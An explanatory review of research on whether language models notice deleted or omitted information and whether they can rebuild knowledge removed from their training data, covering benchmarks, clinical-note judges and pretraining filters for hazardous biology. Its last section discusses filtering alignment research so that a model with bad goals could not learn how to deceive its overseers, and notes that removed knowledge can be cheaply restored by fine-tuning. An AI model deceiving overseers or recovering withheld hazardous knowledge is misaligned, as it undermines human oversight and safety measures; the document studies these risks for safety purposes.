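Suppose a hospital letter lists a patient's diagnoses and medicines but not allergies. A reader must first notice that the entry is missing. Identifying what belongs there, perhaps an allergy to penicillin, takes more information. Drawing the right conclusion from the absence is a separate skill, because the patient may have no allergies, nobody may have asked, or someone may have removed the entry. Researchers have mostly tested models on noticing gaps and drawing conclusions from them.

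### Finding deleted lines

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 14 models could list the lines deleted from a document. Each model received the original and a copy with about a tenth of the lines removed. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers, and pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code), and the two versions together averaged about 5,000 tokens. The models could copy the missing lines from the original, so the test mainly measured whether they noticed which lines were missing.

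The score, called F1, combines recall (the share of missing lines that the model listed) with precision (the share of listed lines that were really missing):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model that copied out the whole original would have 100% recall but only about 10% precision, for an F1 of 18%.

Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with an average of 71.2%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 69.6% when it could reason at length before answering, and GPT-4o scored 42.0%. No model scored above 40% on pull requests.

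The same models were much better at finding additions. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from the Harry Potter books instead of deleting lines, the three models they tested scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on pull requests. On deletions, those three scored 30% to 74% on poems and 29% to 36% on pull requests. A line from Harry Potter stands out in a poem, which may explain part of the difference. But *The Text Uncanny Valley* (Tong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) inserted lines written to match each kind of document, and models still found them more easily than deletions.

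Deleting fewer lines also made the task harder. Fu and colleagues suggest that when several lines in a row are missing, a model that has found the first can keep copying until it reaches a line that wasn't deleted, but it must find scattered single deletions one by one. Removing one sentence from a long file is therefore harder to detect than removing a page.

### Why a deletion is hard to see

Fu and colleagues think the cause lies in attention, the mechanism by which most language models bring together information from different parts of a text. For each token it processes, the model computes a query, a list of numbers that represents what it is looking for, and compares it with a key for each token it can look back at. The better the match, the more that token's content influences the result. Leaving out a scaling constant, the weight on token j is:

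weight on j = exp(q · k_j) / Σ exp(q · k_i)

Here q is the query, k_j is the key of token j, and the sum runs over all the available tokens. The tokens of an inserted line have keys that a query can match, but a deleted line leaves no tokens in the edited copy. To find the deletion, the model has to look for each original line in the copy and detect when there is no match. The weights always add up to 1, so some tokens receive weight even when none of them match.

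To test this idea, Fu and colleagues put a placeholder wherever they had deleted a line. These are the average F1 scores over the three kinds of document:

| Model | No mark | The words "missing line" | Ten underscores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9% | 83.3% | 81.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2% | 62.1% | 54.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 35.5% | 52.1% | 46.5% |

Scores rose by an average of 35.7% of their original value across both placeholders and all three models. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a placeholder also shows the model where to look and how many lines to find, which would help a person too. Even with the better placeholder, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 64.9% on pull requests.

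A black bar or "[REDACTED]" therefore shows that something was withheld and, unlike a silent deletion, gives the model something to attend to.

### What newer models can do

AbsenceBench's 2025 scores are now mainly of historical interest, although the benchmark's website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still lists Gemini 2.5 Flash first. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), which proposes a standard format for describing AI tests, includes a rerun in which Claude 4 Sonnet scored 98.6% on poems and 100% on number sequences.

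Pull requests remained difficult because the model now listed lines that were still there, rather than overlooking deletions. With the original instructions, it found 99.9% of the missing lines but listed an average of 13 lines per document when fewer than four were missing, so its F1 was 44.7%. With more general instructions, it listed 26 lines and its F1 was 23.4%. The overall score also depended on the procedure, rising from 71.3% in the first full run with the original instructions to 96.1% after the researchers split the work into batches of 80 rows, checked the output for missing rows and reran faulty batches.

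Tong and colleagues tested how well GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku could find deletions in contracts, pull requests and long sets of maths problems. All three were far from perfect. Reasoning at length consistently helped GPT-5.2, but in most conditions did not help Gemini 3.0 Flash.

They also inserted stray spaces inside words, a common error when software converts scanned pages to text. On the contracts and maths problems, models got worse at finding deletions as the number of spaces rose to a moderate level, then partly recovered when every letter stood alone. A model may therefore miss a deletion in a badly scanned file that it would catch in clean text.

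More recent models still miss gaps in pictures. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tested nine models on 452 images with an essential part of the subject removed. The models correctly answered that the part was not visible in 39.6% to 70.1% of cases, compared with 97.6% for three human annotators. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 46.9% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 54.2%. When models were wrong, they more often answered that the part was clearly visible than that it was hard to see. They may have been relying on what such a picture normally contains, in which case the expectations that can help a model notice a gap can also make it miss one.

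### Omissions in clinical notes

In AbsenceBench the model could compare the edited copy with the original, which a model reading a redacted file can rarely do. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) studied a task in between, where the model has a source but no complete version of the document. Some clinics use AI "scribes" to turn a recorded consultation into a note, and a second model, called a judge, checks the note against the transcript.

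Fox and colleagues made 500 pairs of notes, each with a checked note and a copy containing one error. They removed a fact, such as a drug allergy, from 298 of the copies and added or altered something in the other 202. They measured how often a judge scored the flawed note below the checked one, counting a tie as half. Guessing would give 0.50. Across eight versions of the judge, the result was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

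In practice, a judge sees one note, without a correct version to compare it with. The version of the judge that flagged the most omissions combined eight yes-or-no answers on whether the note was accurate and complete. It flagged 42.3% of notes with an omission, but also 32.1% of complete ones. Rewording the question, taking more votes and having software optimise the prompt changed how readily the judge flagged notes, but didn't make it much better at distinguishing incomplete notes from complete ones.

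People don't seem to have this weakness, though they are far from reliable. Fox and colleagues cite a separate study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of planted errors, and caught omissions about as often as false statements.

Making the flawed notes was difficult. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, 71 passed verification. Most of the others failed because the fact survived elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally. Anyone who wants to remove a fact from a real document without anyone noticing has the same problem.

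### Checking a note against a list

Detection improved when Fox and colleagues asked about particular facts instead of whether anything was missing. In their fact-by-fact method, one model lists the medically important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. A second step removes weak or duplicate items and grades how serious each omission would be. The judge then checks whether each fact is in the note, and the system raises an alarm if any critical fact is absent.

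The alternative is a single prompt with instructions to list the facts and check them one by one before giving a score. An automated search for better prompts produced it. Its results combine three runs, each with room for the model to reason at length.

| Method | Alarms on notes with an omission | Alarms on complete notes | Likelihood ratio of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open yes-or-no question, asked eight times | 42.3% | 32.1% | 1.3 |
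| Fact-by-fact method | 24.6% | 2.7% | 9 |
| Single prompt that lists facts first | 36.9% | 6.2% | 6 |

An alarm from either of the new methods is good evidence that something is missing, but both methods miss most omissions, so the lack of an alarm is only weak evidence that the note is complete. It lowers the odds of an omission by only about 20% for the fact-by-fact method and 30% for the single prompt.

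The list alone accounts for less than a third of the improvement. On a subset of pairs that Fox and colleagues had set aside for testing, an ordinary judge scored 0.57 on omissions. Giving it the list of facts but asking for one overall score raised this to 0.63, and asking for a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 0.79. A single omission barely changes an overall score when the list has about 38 facts. On average, clean notes covered 95.3% of the listed facts and notes with an omission covered 92.9%, a difference too small to be much use in telling them apart.

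One objection is that the fact-by-fact method resembles the way the researchers built the test, since both start by listing facts from the transcript. A similar method with independently written prompts did just as well on the same pairs, which suggests the result doesn't depend on the exact procedure. A physician also agreed with the fact-by-fact method on all ten notes where it and the best ordinary judge disagreed. The physician didn't know which method had produced which verdict, but had co-written the study.

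Both methods were less discriminating on 261 notes from commercial scribes. The false-alarm rate rose to 22.4% for the fact-by-fact method and 44.2% for the single prompt, partly because real notes leave out more than one thing. With a stricter threshold chosen for these notes, the single prompt caught 32.2% of the notes with a verified omission, at a false-alarm rate of 5.2%.

Both methods also missed nearly all deletions when the note restated the deleted fact elsewhere. Of 57 such cases, the fact-by-fact method caught none and the single prompt caught four. If a redacted file mentioned a fact twice and one mention was deleted, these methods would almost never detect the deletion, but a reader could still find the fact in the other mention.

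### Deciding what an absence means

Even when a model detects that an item is missing from a list, it still has to determine whether the absence is evidence that the item doesn't exist. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with questions such as whether any paper at a conference had a certain phrase in its title. If the phrase doesn't appear, the answer is no when the model has the official index of all titles, but unknown when it has only the top 20 results of a keyword search. Each of the paper's 2,500 pairs of questions uses the same listed items and changes only the description of what the list covers.

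The tests used three fairly small models, Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B and Claude Haiku 4.5. Without special instructions, the models gave a definite "no" in 37% to 76% of the cases where the right answer was "unknown". Explaining the rule and asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced this to between 12% and 28%. The hardest cases were lists where only the kind of source implied that something was missing. For these, the models correctly answered "unknown" at most 28% of the time under any of the four main prompts.

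A model that doesn't notice a silent deletion can form a false belief as well as miss the deleted information. For example, if someone removes a name from a list of people at a meeting, a model that takes the list to be complete will conclude that the person wasn't there.

Doctors' decisions about which tests to order are a familiar source of informative missingness. Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi (2026), in *Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness*, tested whether models could use it. They gave Qwen-3 models of four sizes the laboratory results from 500 patients' first 48 hours in a coronary care unit, and asked for the probability that each patient would die in hospital.

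They scored the answers by log-loss, which is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to what actually happened, so lower scores are better. A model that gives a patient a 90% chance of survival scores 0.11 if the patient survives and 2.30 if the patient dies, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. Answering 50% for everyone would score 0.69.

| What the prompt contained | 4B | 8B | 14B | 32B |
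|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the tests that doctors had ordered | 1.069 | 0.618 | 0.533 | 0.595 |
| The other tests too, marked "Not measured" | 1.047 | 0.633 | 0.534 | 0.572 |
| The same, with an instruction to infer what the gaps mean | 0.878 | 0.609 | 0.568 | 0.644 |
| The same, with an explanation of what the gaps mean | 0.836 | 0.507 | 0.426 | 0.489 |

The column headings give the number of parameters in billions. Marking the gaps barely helped, although placeholders had helped a great deal in AbsenceBench, where the task was only to find the missing text. This task also required knowledge of what a missing test implied about the patient. The explanation supplied that knowledge, for example that doctors may leave out a test because a patient is stable. It lowered the 14B model's log-loss from 0.534 to 0.426, which is like raising the probability it typically gave the actual outcome from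 59% to 65%.

Telling the models to work out for themselves what a missing test meant made the two largest ones perform worse. Kobayashi and colleagues found that larger models tended to raise their estimates of the risk of death, as if a missing test were a bad sign. That inference would have been right for the Bordeaux trauma patients, whose oxygen readings were missing more often when they were badly hurt. A general rule that missing data is a bad sign, or that it is a good one, will fail in one hospital or the other.

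The explanation may have helped partly by making the models more optimistic. If they were overestimating deaths in general, that would have improved their scores whether or not they understood the gaps. Examples of other patients and their outcomes were an unreliable substitute for the explanation. With 50 examples and the gaps marked, the 4B model's score improved from 1.047 to 0.602, but the 14B model's worsened slightly from 0.534 to 0.549.

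### One reading and a deliberate search

Models that fail in this way might still find a gap if they searched for one. Fu and colleagues point out that a simple program can solve their whole test by comparing the two versions line by line. An agent that can run code could write such a program, so its score when reading unaided would be a poor measure of what it could find.

Even without tools, a model does better when it has room to reason. In the clinical study, a model given the single prompt that lists facts first and made to answer immediately caught 10.3% of omissions, barely more than the 9.6% of complete notes on which it raised false alarms. With the same wording and more room to reason, the same model caught 32.1% of omissions and raised false alarms on 2.1% of complete notes. Fu and colleagues found a smaller benefit in 2025. Extended reasoning improved scores by 7.9% and used about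 8,000 extra tokens per document. The reasoning was often several times as long as the document, and they suspect that models were rebuilding the text to find what was missing.

In another respect, the tests were easier than ordinary reading, because the AbsenceBench prompts told the model that lines might be missing and supplied the original. A model summarising a file with a silent deletion gets no such warning, so it needs some other reason to check for missing text, and then something to compare the file with.

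Some files contain evidence that something is missing. If the exhibits jump from 14 to 16, one is absent, and an email that answers an absent message shows that the message existed. For a medical record or a contract, a model can list what such documents normally contain and check for each item. It has much less to go on when the missing item is a document that nobody expected to exist, such as the Frisch–Peierls memorandum of 1940.

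## What a model can reconstruct about topics removed from its training data

A reader can recover missing information without noticing that anything is missing, as Zeldovich and Khariton did when they calculated a critical mass from Peierls's published method. A model could do the same after a developer deletes every document that states a hazardous fact, because the remaining documents may still imply it.

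*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models can infer facts from clues spread across many training documents and use those facts when none of the documents are in the prompt. This is called out-of-context reasoning. Because a model can't look back at the documents, training must already have combined the clues in its parameters.

### A city known only by its distances

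The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on short statements about places with made-up names. A typical statement gave the distance between "City 50337" and Sydney as 16,900 km, and others gave compass directions. City 50337 was Paris, but none of the statements named it. The other hidden places were São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. Every known city was at least 2,000 km from the hidden place, so a model couldn't get the answer from a near neighbour. The researchers also added noise to the distances so they wouldn't match figures from pretraining.

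The researchers trained ten copies of the model, each with its own codenames and 25,225 statements, 5,045 for each hidden place. They then asked which city each codename stood for, without giving distances in the prompt or letting the models reason in writing. The models named the right city 56% of the time. When asked about a typical local food, with wrong options from neighbouring countries, they gave the right answer an average probability of 57%.

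A model that often answers "Paris" will sometimes be right by luck. To measure this, Treutlein and colleagues asked the same question about randomly chosen codenames and checked how often the model still answered "Paris". With five hidden cities, a model can be right by luck at most 20% of the time on average.

Locating the hidden place takes little information. One distance puts it on a circle around the known city, two circles cross at no more than two points, and a third distance usually shows which point is right. Picking one of 4,000 large cities takes about 12 bits, the same unit used earlier for redacted names. A distance accurate to within 300 km narrows a range of 20,000 km to a band 600 km wide, which provides roughly 5 bits. Three such distances could therefore be enough, and the models had thousands of statements about each place.

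GPT-3.5 did much worse when the researchers put up to 200 of the training examples in its prompt instead of fine-tuning it on them, and it essentially failed on the city task. This suggests that the fine-tuned models had stored the answer during training, rather than working it out from recalled distances when asked. The researchers didn't let either version reason in writing, though doing so would probably have helped the one with the distances in its prompt.

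### Where the inference succeeds and fails

The other four tasks hid something more abstract than a city:

| Task | Training examples | What was hidden | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | Single tosses of named coins | How often each coin lands heads | Low accuracy, but a detectable difference between coins |
| Functions | Inputs and outputs of 19 named functions | The definition of each function | Right for most simple functions, such as x + 14, but poor when a function both multiplied and added |
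| Mixture of functions | Inputs and outputs of two unnamed functions | Which two functions they were | Poor, but better than the baseline |
| Parity | Whether sums of hidden 0s and 1s were odd or even | The value of each variable | 80% average probability on the right value, where guessing gives 50% |

The coin experiment shows most clearly that models can add up weak evidence. A single head is only 1.14 times as likely from a coin that lands heads 80% of the time as from one that lands heads 70% of the time. The researchers calculated that telling the two apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 tosses. From the probabilities the models gave, the researchers could identify the coin used in training for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models.

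Models were much weaker at combining two things they had inferred. When asked to apply one hidden function to the result of another, they beat the baseline by only 6%. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that 2024 models were unlikely to make such inferences where safety was at stake, since that would require much more complex reasoning. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they gave to both models.

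Later work also found the ability unreliable. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, trained models on descriptions of three fictitious chatbots. "Pangolin" always replied in German, "Albatross" gave only wrong yes-or-no answers, and "Axolotl" used words that began with vowels. They then showed the models a conversation in one of these styles and asked for the chatbot's name. GPT-4o could identify Pangolin but struggled with the other two. It was less likely to name Axolotl after seeing examples of Axolotl's style than after seeing no examples.

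### What fine-tuning adds to the model

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) examines what such training changes inside Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. In many cases, the training had roughly the same effect as adding one fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal calculations. The vector pushes the model towards a concept it already has. In a model trained to choose cautious options, for example, the added vector favoured words such as "lowering" and "cautious" in several languages. The researchers also got the same kind of generalisation by training only a steering vector and leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

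This explanation makes the Paris result less alarming for anyone who filters data. GPT-3.5 had learned a great deal about Paris in pretraining, including its location, country and food. It lacked only the link between Paris and a codename. Once fine-tuning supplied that link, the model could use everything else it had learned about the city. If a developer had removed every mention of Paris from a model's training data, the model would have no concept of Paris for fine-tuning to link to the codename.

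This explanation probably doesn't cover every case. Treutlein and colleagues found that models could define functions such as x + 883, which can't have appeared often in pretraining, so a model can also assemble something new from familiar parts. The results also depend on which layers are adapted. When Wang and colleagues adapted every layer of Gemma, the model almost completely failed to infer the hidden cities and functions. Adapting a single well-chosen layer worked well for a function and partly for a city.

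### Removing a subject before training

Researchers have to train a model from scratch to find out what it can reconstruct about a subject missing from its training data. Fine-tuning experiments can't show this, because they add clues to a model already trained on text about almost every subject.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models to remove knowledge related to biological threats. They trained each model on 550 billion tokens and measured this knowledge with a public set of questions designed to be harmless in themselves. For the main stage of training, their filter dropped the 8.42% of documents that contained two or more terms from a blocklist. A shorter final stage used more carefully chosen text, and one version of the filter for that stage passed flagged documents to a small classifier, which could put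 harmless ones back.

On the original multiple-choice test for the missing knowledge, always picking the longest answer scored 46%, while random guessing among four options would average 25%. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version of the test in which the model judged each answer without seeing the others.

On that version, the filtered models scored no better than chance, and the researchers saw no loss on unrelated general knowledge. The models had not reconstructed the removed answers from hundreds of billions of tokens of other text, and further training on Wikipedia articles didn't help.

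In another experiment, the researchers trained filtered models on deliberately false rewrites of the removed papers, expecting this to suppress the knowledge further, but test scores often rose. They suspect that the text familiarised the models with biological language, which helped them guess, so a slightly higher score doesn't prove that a model has recovered the facts.

At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to score each document for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They removed documents above a threshold and trained a model from scratch on the rest. Accuracy on a test of hazardous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on tests of general knowledge, code or prose. Guessing gives 25%, so the share of above-chance performance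 that survived was:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 67%

The filter thus removed a third of the measured knowledge. Some of the remaining two thirds may have come from harmful documents that the classifier missed, some from ordinary science, and some from inference. The study doesn't separate these sources, but the near-chance scores in *Deep Ignorance* suggest that inference was not the main one. If it were, the stricter filter used in that paper should have left a similar remainder. The comparison is tentative because the two studies used different models and their subjects only partly overlapped.

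Filters can also fail in ways that are hard to predict. In Chen and colleagues' study, a prompted version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best classifier on artificial test documents. But when they added it as a second step after their main classifier, the combination slightly increased hazardous knowledge. The researchers think real pretraining documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

Developers already use such filters. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that it reused GPT-4o's filters for hazardous material when it trained its open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account by EleutherAI, the research group behind the 6.9-billion-parameter models, points out that companies don't publish how much they remove or what effect it has.

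### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

Deleting whole documents is imprecise, because the information to be removed may be one sentence in an otherwise harmless page. OpenAI trained its early model GPT-2 on English web pages, but some of those pages quoted a little French, and the model learned basic French from the quotations. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, cite this as a reason to filter individual tokens. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to remove it while keeping the rest of biology.

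The researchers filtered medical tokens in two ways. Loss masking lets the model read the tokens but gives it no training signal for predicting them. Removal also replaces the tokens with a placeholder, so the model never sees them. The researchers trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and compared them with models trained on unfiltered text.

Their headline result is that removal slowed the largest model's learning of medicine by a factor of more than 7,000. The measure is a ratio:

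slowdown = computation used to train the filtered model / computation an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

The filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters predicted medical articles about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. Filtering out whole documents instead produced a model that matched an unfiltered one trained with about 1/30 of the computation.

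The researchers scaled up training data along with the models, so computation grew roughly with the square of the number of parameters. A 30-fold reduction in effective computation therefore corresponds to a model about 5.5 times smaller, which means document filtering left the largest model with the medical ability of an unfiltered one of about 330 million parameters. For token removal, the 7,000-fold reduction corresponds to a model about 84 times smaller, with about 21 million parameters. That is smaller than any model in the study, so the 7,000 figure seems to depend on extending the curve for unfiltered models beyond the sizes tested. The difference between the two methods is too large for this to change which one worked better.

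A slowdown of 7,000 describes how little a model learned about medicine from everything else. Someone who has medical articles can restore the missing knowledge with far less than 7,000 times as much computation, by training the model on them.

The largest filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams. Their written answers to health questions were often nonsense, and one described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". They could still distinguish medical text from other text almost as well as unfiltered models, at least according to a simple classifier that read their internal activations, but they did worse at separating neurology from infectious disease.

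### How much the remaining text gives away

The fine-tuned models inferred a city from indirect evidence, while the filtered models mostly failed to infer biology or medicine from it. One reason is that GPT-3.5 was fine-tuned on 5,045 statements about each hidden place, all similar in form and tied to the same codename. Pretraining text contains no such collection, and any clues to a missing laboratory result are scattered among hundreds of billions of tokens about other things. Treutlein and colleagues expected this to make the inference harder, though they also thought more varied data might help.

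The amount of missing information also varies by topic. Naming a city takes about 12 bits if the model already knows the candidates. A long procedure contains many choices, such as materials, quantities, temperatures and the order of steps, and general knowledge settles only some of them. A model could plausibly infer what kind of procedure must exist and still get most of the details wrong.

Larger models should be better at inferring missing facts, but they are also better at learning from documents that state those facts. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, measured both effects in models that learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some on all known types of protein and others with viral proteins removed. In one test,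 the models predicted the effects of mutations and were scored on how well their rankings matched laboratory results, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

As the unfiltered models grew, their score on viral proteins rose by 0.196. The filtered models' score rose by 0.071, or 36% as much (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%). On other proteins, the filtered models improved 99% as much as the unfiltered ones. Some knowledge of viral proteins therefore carried over from data about other organisms, and larger models extracted more of it. Some of this knowledge may have come from close relatives of viral proteins, which this version of the filter left in.

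The gap between filtered and unfiltered models still widened with size, as Rathi and Radford had found for medicine. A developer who compares the two at each size will therefore conclude that filtering works better on larger models. But the filtered protein models also improved as they grew, which is less reassuring for someone worried about what a model can do in absolute terms.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that filtering training data seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because insulting someone or agreeing to a harmful request requires no precise information, so a model can learn to do it from many kinds of text, whereas a scientific fact usually comes from a small number of documents that a filter can remove.

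### When someone supplies the missing text

A model that can't reconstruct a fact can still use it when someone provides it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Without the abstracts, models trained on filtered data scored near chance. With the relevant abstract in the prompt, they did almost as well as the model trained on unfiltered data. Filtering had removed facts but not the ability to read a passage and answer a question about it.

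O'Brien and colleagues note that a model may offer limited extra help when a search tool supplies the text, because the user could run the same search. They also say that companies that control access to their models could benefit from filtering a subject out of pretraining and giving only trusted users a database about it.

Fine-tuning is another way to supply the removed text. In *Deep Ignorance*, the filtered models improved after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of such text, but were still worse than the unfiltered model. Filtering was more than ten times as resistant to fine-tuning as the unlearning methods it was compared with. EleutherAI calls this tamper resistance rather than robustness, and expects that enough good data would overcome it.

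The computation for this kind of retraining is cheap. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such run cost about $50. For their own largest protein model, $47 to $79 of computation fully restored performance on viral proteins to the unfiltered level. Good data may cost much more. O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of over $200,000 for creating the data sets and tests they used, and they expect truly dangerous material to be harder to collect.

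Researchers disagree about whether larger models are harder to retrain on a removed topic. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less retraining as a share of their original training, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed more. *DETER* (2026) tests whether repeatedly suppressing a subject during pretraining can make it harder to teach the model later.

### Whether removed knowledge can be worked out again

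A more basic objection to filtering is that a sufficiently capable model could in principle rediscover the removed knowledge, since people first discovered it without being able to read about it. To prevent this, a developer would have to remove the general science from which the discovery follows, which would make the model useless for much legitimate work. Chen and colleagues accept that general scientific ability can serve both harmful and harmless purposes, and leave open how precisely a filter can separate the two.

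People often argue that deriving a missing fact may take too much work. The amount of work depends partly on whether the fact can be worked out by reasoning or has to be measured. Zeldovich and Khariton could calculate a critical mass, but German physicists had to measure how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. A model that can only reason can't obtain a fact that depends on an experiment, unless other published measurements imply it.

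A model is also much more likely to reconstruct a long procedure if it can check intermediate steps. Suppose a procedure has 20 steps and the model has a 50% chance of getting each one right. Its chance of getting them all right in one try is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. If it can test each step before moving on, it needs only about 40 attempts on average across all the steps. In software and mathematics, such tests often take little effort. In laboratory science, a test may take weeks and require equipment and materials, and the model would need someone to run it.

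The most direct experiments on rediscovery use models trained only on old text. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), an overview of this work, explains that telling a modern model to behave as if it had an earlier cutoff doesn't reliably remove its later knowledge. Researchers therefore train models from scratch. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model they trained on 260 billion tokens of pre-1931 English text. They hope larger versions will show whether a model can arrive at inventions made after its cutoff, such as the helicopter Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935.

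So far, researchers have tested whether models trained only on text from before around 1930 can learn to program. Digital computers didn't exist then, so the researchers put a few example programs in the prompt and gave the models 100 attempts at each new problem. The models solved far fewer problems than similar ones trained on the modern web, though they improved slowly with size. Every correct answer was either a simple one-line program or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, a model received a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places, and wrote the matching decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

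This is weak evidence about what the strongest models of 2026 could do. Talkie is far smaller, and machine transcription errors in much of its training text make learning less efficient. The other experiments have similar limits. Treutlein and colleagues didn't let their models reason in writing, the filtered language models had at most 6.9 billion parameters, and those in *Deep Ignorance* had no training in following instructions. None of these studies asked a large filtered model to work out what was missing and gave it a long time to reason and a way to run code. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge in practice from harmless data that has passed a filter.

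Written reasoning could greatly help a model reconstruct a removed topic, because it lets the model bring scattered facts together in its context window, where the filtered models used information well. Unlearning researchers have begun to account for this. *REDaCT* (2026) counts unlearning in a reasoning model as successful only if the model doesn't reconstruct the forgotten information in its written reasoning either.

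*Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes a more direct test. Researchers would remove a known scientific result from a model, along with the knowledge that directly leads to it, and then ask the model to derive the result from what remains. If the removal was complete, success would show that the model can rebuild the knowledge.

Models trained on old text show how hard it is to remove a topic completely. Levine and colleagues used a classifier to exclude documents from after 1930, but their model, Talkie, could still give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such facts can enter through a misdated catalogue entry or a modern introduction to an old book. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for leaks by asking models about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025, and treats a correct answer about anything after the cutoff as a sign of leakage.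 This check is harder to apply to scientific discoveries, because a model that answers correctly may have read about the discovery or worked it out.

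## Whether a model would infer that information was withheld from it

A model can work out a missing fact without knowing that anyone removed it. It might also realise that its developer had kept a subject from it and still know almost nothing about that subject. Similarly, in 1942 Flyorov inferred from the absence of new fission papers that the research had become secret, but the absence didn't tell him what the research had found.

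To conclude that its developer withheld something, a model would have to notice a gap in its knowledge, rule out ordinary causes such as its training cutoff, attribute the gap to somebody's choice, and guess the reason. It could fail at any of these steps.

The question matters most when the missing subject is AI itself. In 2023 the AI researcher Beren Millidge proposed removing research on machine learning and on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, from training data. Millidge argued that a model with bad goals could deceive its overseers only if it knew a great deal about how people train and check models, and that it could not derive most of this from unrelated text. Millidge guessed that dropping the main alignment forums and the machine-learning preprints would remove about 80% of the relevant material.

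One objection to filtering is that models can't help with alignment research if they have never read any. Millidge would therefore first test a model trained without this research, then teach the subject to models that passed, while still withholding the most sensitive details of the tests. O'Brien, Kitts and colleagues, of Geodesic Research and Redwood Research, have since trained models with and without text relevant to subverting oversight. The filtered models knew significantly less about that subject but kept their general knowledge of machine learning, which supports Millidge's expectation that such a filter would do little harm to a model's other abilities.

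### Noticing the gap

Models can tell, to some extent, whether they know a particular thing. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews studies in which larger models' confidence matched their accuracy fairly well, and others in which researchers trained models to recognise questions they couldn't answer. *AwarenessBench* (2026) tests this by having a model answer a question and then say in a separate turn whether it was able to answer correctly.

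In these tests, the question points to what the model may not know. Noticing unprompted that a whole subject is missing is probably harder, as it was with missing lines in documents. *The Severance Problem* (2026) argues that models don't keep track of which categories of information they lack. Its examples concern the user's life. A model that knows nothing about a user's finances, for instance, also doesn't register that the user has a financial situation it hasn't heard about. The paper proposes giving the model a list of categories to consider, but a developer who wanted to hide a subject would be unlikely to include it.

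The nearest thing to a direct test comes from models trained on old text. *A Language Model from 1913* reports that such models generally kept to their cutoff dates when asked whether they knew about particular events. But the question described the event, so a "no" shows only that the model didn't recognise it. The paper also notes that a model may have read about an event in training and be unable to recall it. A model may therefore be unable to distinguish a subject that somebody removed from one it has forgotten.

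References left in the data after filtering are a better clue. The main filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed documents only if they contained at least two blocked terms, so passing mentions could remain. A model might learn from these that a technique exists and that people discuss it, without learning how it works.

The filtered model in O'Brien and colleagues' study really did lack the removed biology knowledge. They gave it almost 99,000 practice documents with multiple-choice questions, in case it was merely unused to the format, and it still scored well below the unfiltered model on that material. But no published experiment appears to have asked a filtered model whether anything is missing from its knowledge, or why. Tice and colleagues, whose work on filtering text about AI is discussed below, have released models that could be used for such a test, though they may be too small to reason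 well about the question.

### Ruling out ordinary causes

Most of what a model doesn't know is missing for dull reasons, which leave gaps of different shapes:

| Cause | What is missing | What the model should still know |
|---|---|---|
| Training cutoff | Everything after a certain date, on all subjects | Earlier work on the same subject |
| Licensing | Texts from particular publishers | The same facts from other publishers |
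| Deduplication, the removal of repeated text | Extra copies | The contents of the remaining copy |
| Rarity | Details that few documents mention | Well-known facts about the subject |
| Topic filter | One subject, across dates and publishers | Neighbouring subjects, and passing mentions of the missing one |

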